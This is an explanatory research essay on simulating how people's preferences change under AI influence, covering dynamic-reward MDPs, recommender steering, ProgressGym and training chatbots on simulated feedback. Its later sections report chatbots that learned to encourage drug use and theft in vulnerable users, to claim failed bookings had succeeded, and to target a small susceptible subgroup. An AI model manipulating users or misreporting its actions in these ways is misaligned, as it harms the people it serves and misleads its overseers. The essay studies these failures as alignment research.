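An ordinary Markov decision process describes an AI that acts in steps. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R. Carroll and colleagues add the person's changing mind to get a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP):

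M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. Each one, θ, covers anything that affects how the person judges the AI, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function R_θ. The same action can therefore earn a high score from someone today and a low one next year. The transition function now covers the person as well as the world:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

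Because the AI's action aₜ is one of the inputs, the AI can influence what the person will want next.

In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob hates them at first and scores the first showing −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later showing +100. The total is −100 after one turn, 0 after two and +100 after three, so an AI that maximises the total over three or more turns will convert Bob and keep him converted.

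No single policy is best by the standards of both Bobs. Carroll and colleagues call this normative ambiguity. Mathematics can't resolve it, because the same numbers could also describe cases where the influence seems welcome, such as someone who dreads physiotherapy before starting it and is glad of it afterwards.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI in this situation and find a weakness in each.

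| Objective | Preferences used to judge the AI's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the AI influenced them |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on their natural path |
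| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | May leave the AI able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Still allows influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may rate the AI worse than inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that passes |

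Common training methods resemble the first three. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time is similar to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Chatbot training usually resembles final reward, because people compare finished answers that may already have persuaded or flattered them. Learning a reward function once and then training against it is close to initial reward.

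An AI that maximizes initial reward can still change people's preferences as a side effect, even though it gains nothing from the change because only their initial preferences count. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

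The analysis assumes that the designers already know everyone's possible preferences and how they change. Even a perfect simulator could therefore show how each of these objectives affects people, but not which version of a person the AI should satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on DR-MDPs, argues that influence is unavoidable and not always bad, so alignment should be about how preferences develop. That would make an accurate account of how they develop even more important.

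### What a simulator has to supply

To fill in a DR-MDP, a simulated population has to supply three things about preferences:

- **Starting preferences.** These are the values of θ at the first step, and how common each one is.
- **Change without the AI.** Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from the way preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Simulated people who drift on their own, as some did when researchers merely repeated the questions, give a false picture of that natural path.
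- **Responses to the AI.** This is the part of T that depends on the AI's actions, and the one that conformity, too many neutral answers and inflated persuasion effects would distort.

An invented example shows how much can depend on the third. An assistant has ten turns with a user and can either give plain answers or steer the user towards new tastes. Plain answers earn a reward of 1.0 a turn. Steering earns only 0.6 a turn until the user's tastes shift, and 1.2 a turn after that. If the shift takes k turns, steering earns

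0.6k + 1.2(10 − k) = 12 − 0.6k

and plain answers earn 10. Steering therefore pays if the shift takes three turns or fewer. Suppose simulated users shift after two turns but real people need six.

| Objective | Plain answers | Steering, simulated users | Steering, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 10.0 | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| Initial reward | 10.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Final reward | 10.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

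Under real-time reward, an assistant trained on the simulated users learns to steer, although steering real people would lower its reward. If released, it will annoy real users for six turns and change their tastes without earning more reward. The speed of the shift doesn't matter under the other two objectives, because they score all ten turns by the person's first or last tastes. How accurate a simulator needs to be therefore depends on the objective as well as on the people it simulates.

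The incentive to steer also depends on the length of the interaction. Over H turns, steering earns 1.2H − 0.6k and plain answers earn H, so steering earns more when H is greater than 3k. With real people who need six turns, that means conversations of more than 18 turns. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for real-time reward when a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than any the AI could earn without it, influencing the person earns more reward once the AI plans far enough ahead. A simulator that is accurate over ten turns therefore can't rule out an incentive to steer over a year of daily use.

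### Simulated users who never change

The opposite error is harder to notice. *PrefIx* (2026) tests whether AI agents adapt to how people like to work with them, for example quickly or with detailed explanations. Each simulated user gets one of 31 preference settings and keeps it throughout the simulation. Fixed preferences are reasonable for testing whether an agent can work out what someone wants. But because the agent can't change these users' preferences, the test can't reveal an incentive to do so.

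In the invented example, steering simulated users who never shift earns 6.0, and an assistant trained on them will give plain answers. If real people shift after two turns, steering them would earn 10.8. The assistant may behave well on release, but further training on real users' feedback could teach it to steer, and its developers would have had no warning from the simulation.

Testing on simulated users whose preferences are too stable can also lead researchers to reject a safeguard that real people need. Suppose a safeguard stops the assistant from steering users but makes plain answers slightly less helpful, so that they score 0.9 per turn instead of 1, and researchers judge the total over ten turns by users' original tastes. If users' tastes never shift, the assistant gives plain answers anyway, and the safeguard lowers the total from 10 to 9. If their tastes shift after two turns,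 the assistant steers them when there is no safeguard, and the safeguard raises the total from 6 to 9.

### Preference change from equations

The oldest way to simulate changing preferences is to write a rule for how they change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues adapted a theory from economics in which people partly choose their own preferences. At each step, simulated users move towards preferences that are easier to satisfy with the content they expect to see, without giving up too much of what they like now. Users with certain tastes also choose less randomly, so a recommender can gain by moving people towards those tastes.

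The table shows the total value of the content users chose, judged in three ways. In the last column, it is judged by the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations, as a stand-in for natural change.

| Recommender | By preferences at each moment | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
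| Plans ahead, trained on all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender scores highest of the three on users' current preferences and lowest on the other two measures. It pushed users' tastes towards a single point, while the third recommender kept them closer to where they started.

Carroll and colleagues then treated the rules as unknown. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories containing only what a company would see (the items on offer and the user's choices) and used it as a simulator to train and evaluate new recommenders. Both recommenders trained on all three measures scored higher in the learned simulator than both trained on current preferences alone, as they did under the true rules. The simulator swapped the order of the best two, whose true totals were close (16.05 and 15.52), and got some values badly wrong. These results are encouraging for comparing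 methods that differ a lot.

However, the "true" users in this test were also simulated, so the study involved no real people, and its designers deliberately chose conditions in which manipulation would be advantageous. With a company's real records, researchers could partly check the predictions by comparing predicted choices with actual ones. They could not check predicted preferences this way, because nobody observes preferences directly.

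Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use equations to study whole societies in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Four things move a user's values V: random exploration, the average values of the user's neighbours, the assistant, and learning from the environment. The last two add

α(M − V) + w(E − V)

to V at each step. Here M is the assistant's picture of the user's values, E is the set of values that would suit current conditions best, and α and w set the strength of the two pulls. The assistant keeps its picture up to date by moving M a fraction λ of the way towards V at each step.

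Their main worry is value lock-in, in which people keep values that no longer suit their circumstances. The equations show how a helpful assistant can cause it. Take one user, leave out exploration and neighbours, and let E move steadily by v per step. M then trails V by v/λ, and the user trails E by

v(1 + α/λ) / w

With v = 0.01 and w = λ = 0.1, the user lags by 0.1 without an assistant and by 0.3 with one whose pull is α = 0.2. Although the assistant's only objective is to match the user, it triples the lag because it matches the user's past preferences.

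Whether this would happen to real people depends on α/λ, the ratio of how strongly assistants pull to how quickly they update. Tomašev and colleagues vary such quantities across simulations to find where lock-in appears. They present their framework as a first step that needs little computation, to be followed by larger simulations with language-model agents. Those agents would have to respond realistically to the assistant without being given an explicit rule.

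### Preference change from historical texts

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the projects that use historical language models to simulate changes in values. The researchers continued training two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 separately on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, producing 18 models. Each model stands in for the people of its century, and each step of the simulation covers a century. To compare values, the researchers asked each model 5,104 moral questions and summarised its answers as 19 numbers.

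The framework sets an AI three tasks. The first is to keep up with values as they change, and the second is to anticipate later values. In the third, influence runs both ways. The AI learns from the human stand-in, and the researchers train the stand-in first on answers from the next century's model and then on the AI's answers. Qiu and colleagues describe this as the simplest possible way to simulate the influence of AI on people. Their two main approaches were retraining the AI on each century's values and extrapolating from past trends. With one training algorithm, extrapolation scored up to 38.96 out of 45 on the third task and retraining scored 36.65. With another algorithm, retraining scored 38.65, and extrapolation damaged the AI so badly that it could no longer follow instructions.

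Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. On some groups of moral questions, the models for different centuries gave nearly the same answers. An AI that never changed might therefore also score well, but the results don't include such an AI for comparison. Qiu and colleagues compared the historical models with one another and admit that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

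Modern attitudes could have entered the models in at least two ways. Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, and another modern model had cleaned up the old texts and translated them into modern English. When asked about God and the King, the 13th-century model sounded more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject: "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God."

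No evidence from people supports the step from AI output to changed human values. Training a model on an AI's answers makes it imitate them, but a person who reads the same answers may ignore them or react against them.

### Training on simulated feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated users with prompted language models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a chatbot, and in most of their tests another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. After each round of training, the new chatbot talked to more simulated users.

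Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and theft in users who wanted encouragement. It also learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting vulnerable, meaning that those users rated harmful validation highly. The chatbot learned to behave badly with them and properly with the rest. In a version where the only visible difference between users was their favourite colour, it learned to target those who liked red.

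A simulation that gets average reactions right could miss this behaviour. Suppose that in the steering example, 10% of users shift after two turns and the other 90% never do. Steering everyone gives an average of 6.48, compared with 10 from plain answers, but steering only the susceptible 10% gives 0.1 × 10.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.08. A simulator therefore has to represent the most easily influenced people as well as the typical ones. This is a problem for prompted models, which tend to produce many small shifts where people make a few large ones.

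Most of the simulated users' preferences stayed the same, and the chatbot learned to exploit the users' fixed tendency to reward certain replies. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming and distinguish it from deeper and more lasting changes in what people want. They come closest to simulating influence in a setting where users ask whether to try something risky, such as gambling. A model estimates how likely each user is to go ahead after reading the reply, and users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

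The researchers did not test the chatbot on real people, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), who found similar effects with human raters in lower-stakes tasks. They also argue that their conclusion is realistic even if typical users don't give feedback of this kind, as long as a small minority do. This is a good reason to take the failure seriously, but it doesn't show how often the failure would occur. The researchers chose the 2% figure themselves and did not estimate how many people are vulnerable.

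### For and against simulated users

The strongest reason for using simulated users is that no real people are harmed. Researchers can let a chatbot encourage theft thousands of times in an afternoon, then repeat the experiment with every safeguard they think of. Williams and colleagues used simulated users to find that filtering harmful conversations out of the training data could backfire. Their booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

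As in simulated persuasion experiments, researchers can simulate the same user with and without the AI, which is the comparison used to define influence. If they wrote the rules for how preferences change, they also know each user's true preferences at every step.

The main argument against training AI on simulated users is that training demands more of a simulator than an opinion survey does. An AI in training tries many kinds of behaviour and repeats whatever the simulated users reward, so exploiting a rare flaw in them can become its main strategy. Moore and colleagues found such a flaw in a prompted target that started with a belief of 1 out of 100 in the claim that felons should regain the right to vote. GPT-5's arguments raised that belief to 93, but when the target started at 99 and GPT-5 argued the other side, its belief did not change. Across 27 claims, the average gap between arguing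 for and against was 24 points for this type of target and 15 for a plainly prompted one, compared with 8 for their Bayesian-network target. An AI trained on users like these could learn that it is rewarded for pushing people in only one direction, even if real people respond equally to both.

Training a model to be a pleasant assistant may make the problem worse. Anthis and colleagues warn that friendly models can simulate people who are unrealistically agreeable, and that a simulation can match human answers while producing them in a very different way from humans. An AI in training is likely to encounter situations where that difference matters, because it keeps trying things that nobody has checked.

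Better simulators also carry a risk. Moore and colleagues point out that a realistic simulated target of persuasion is as useful for practising manipulation as for detecting it.

### Four uses with different requirements

How much these objections matter depends on what researchers want to learn.

| Use | What simulated users have to get right | Human evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Preferences that change in a known way | None |
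| Finding failures | Reactions that some real people could have | Evidence that such people exist |
| Comparing methods | Whatever decides which method comes out ahead | Measurements of those quantities |
| Estimating real effects | How many people change, how fast and how far | Answers from people in the same setting |

A realistic simulated user can make an algorithm harder to debug. To test whether a new algorithm notices changing preferences, a researcher is better off with a simulated user whose preferences change after exactly two turns, because any failure must then come from the algorithm. A few lines of code can simulate such a user without a language model. ProgressGym and the recommender study are most convincing as tests of this kind.

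Simulated users are also well suited to finding failures, because researchers can investigate each suspicious behaviour before concluding that it is real. Anthis and colleagues make a similar case for using simulations in exploratory research, where finding possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. But if an AI never manipulates its simulated users, that doesn't show it won't manipulate real people, because the simulated users may have been impossible to manipulate.

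Comparisons between methods need more care, since the invented safeguard was worth having with one kind of user and harmful with another. Researchers can repeat the comparison with simulated users who shift after two turns, after six and never. If one method wins every time, exactly how fast the simulated users shift doesn't matter. If the ranking changes, researchers learn what to measure in people, which in the steering example is whether they shift within three turns.

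Estimating real effects requires human data, but the study need not be dangerous. Volunteers could talk to an assistant that steers something harmless, such as their taste in music or writing style, while a comparison group uses one that doesn't. Researchers would ask both groups about their tastes after every turn and again weeks later. They would need to look at individuals as well as the average, because the chatbot in the feedback experiment readily singled out 2% of its users. If 2% of people shifted within three turns, a random sample of 149 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Finding none would be fairly good evidence that fewer than 2% of people shift that quickly, but only for the kind of taste and length of conversation studied.
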